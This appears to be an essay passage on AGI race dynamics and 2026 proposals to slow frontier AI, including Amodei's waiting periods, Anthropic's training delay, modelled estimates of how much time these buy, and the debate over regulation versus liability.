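Fisher and Severini call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists are certain of the transformation, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-term forecasts about technology but expect different trends. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think such forecasts have little value.

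The record of long-run forecasts gives strong skeptics some support. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a weak skeptic who prefers curves that level off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

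Fisher and Severini put the burden of proof on transformationalists, who have to make several arguments to show that AGI is coming: that machine intelligence is possible and we could recognize it, that history will keep following its past pattern, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Strong transformationalists have to be certain of all this, and Fisher and Severini think such certainty is closer to faith than science.

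This is a fair criticism of the claim that transformation *must* happen. It sets too high a standard for the claim that transformation *probably* will, which doesn't require exponential progress to continue indefinitely. A few more years of rapid progress might be enough. Someone who is sure that AGI will change little also has a heavy burden of proof.

Fisher and Severini's most important argument bearing on premise 5 is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Competitors who think AGI is inevitable race to reach it first.

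A simple game shows when this could happen. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 10 if both hold back and at 6 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. A company that is sure its rival will hold back does better by holding back too (10 rather than 8). If it is sure its rival will race, it does better by racing (6 rather than 2). Holding back is the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Telling both companies that a race is inevitable could therefore cause a race that neither wanted.

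But if racing alone were worth 12, each company would race whatever it believed about the other, and slowing down would require an outside authority that could punish racing. So belief drives the race only if the competitors would rather slow down together than race alone.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Many employees of the leading AI companies want to be able to slow AI development. In July 2026, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. It warns that AI capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, which is easier to agree on than an actual slowdown. Anthropic's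 chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement and Anthropic endorsed it, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower improvement in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as an employee. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first.

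Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety work.

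### How much time would these measures buy?

Pausing training for six weeks delays progress by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that Anthropic's decision to pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because research doesn't stop. Staff can keep improving the training method, so the model they start in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that help would have made research 6% faster, for example, the loss is about two and a half days of progress.

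Waiting periods delay progress more if companies apply them to every model. The table gives median delays for two of Lifland's milestones. It also includes estimates for superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's takeoff model.

| Waiting period | AI matches the best AI researchers | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
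|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

A 14-day wait for each new generation of AI would delay superintelligence by more than 14 days, but by less than the sum of the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations, so the waits would total 84 days. Gould and Bostock get a delay of less than half that because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

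A mandatory wait also sets a minimum generation time, which rules out a mathematical singularity but not extremely fast growth. But a company could get around the rule by making many small improvements that don't count as new models. Lifland generously assumes in these figures that the wait applies to those improvements too.

Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI, especially if OpenAI and Google don't also wait.

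Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. Mechanize agrees but wants to get there sooner.

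Slowing progress for that long would take stronger tools than a waiting period. Lifland favors caps on the computing power that companies can use for AI research. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes limits on pretraining loss as helpful but weaker, partly because developers could game them. The United States and China would also need a way to check each other's data centers. So far the White House has taken steps toward an incident hotline with China, which is a much smaller measure than inspections.

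### The case against regulation

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has been the most prominent opponent of Amodei's proposals. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He is happy for companies to slow down if they want to, but *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants them disciplined by product liability rather than a system of government approval. In December he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

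Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. This is a reasonable worry about audits and licenses, but a less convincing objection to a waiting period, which would apply only to models that advance the frontier and so would mostly slow the leaders.

Liability doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which models are dangerous, and it gives companies, which know their own systems best, a reason to make them safe. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, while the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it has far too little reason to be careful. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier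 Essay*, agrees that liability isn't enough on its own.

Slowing down also has drawbacks. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring cures that would extend billions of lives. About 60 million people die every year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million preventable deaths. That loss is serious, but it has to be weighed against the risks. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Keller takes the lives lost to delay seriously and wants lifesaving technology such as self-driving cars to spread faster, but still thinks society needs time to prepare for AGI.

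For now, politics may be a bigger obstacle to slowing AI than any of these arguments. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Control of Congress is about to change, and calls for restrictions are growing, but a new law would take longer than some forecasts allow.

### Limiting AGI after it exists

If AGI arrives before an agreement does, governments could still restrict its use. They could require a doctor to approve treatments or an officer to approve attacks. These rules would add to the unplanned delays that slow adoption anyway. They are easiest to enforce where the work is visible and a known organization is responsible, as in a hospital or a bank.

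Limits on AGI are hardest to enforce inside AI companies, where AGI could do the most to speed up further progress. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company is using its newest model to design the next one. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help, because they would see how the company uses its models, but they couldn't do anything about a stolen copy of a model running in another country.

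Countries that restrict AGI would also come under pressure from countries that don't. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 2% a year and the other by 3%, the second will be only about 10% larger after a decade, a gap many voters might accept for the sake of safety or jobs. If the rates are 10% and 30%, the second will be more than five times as large. Limits on AGI would therefore be harder to keep if its economic effects were as large as the pivotal-threshold argument predicts than if they were modest.
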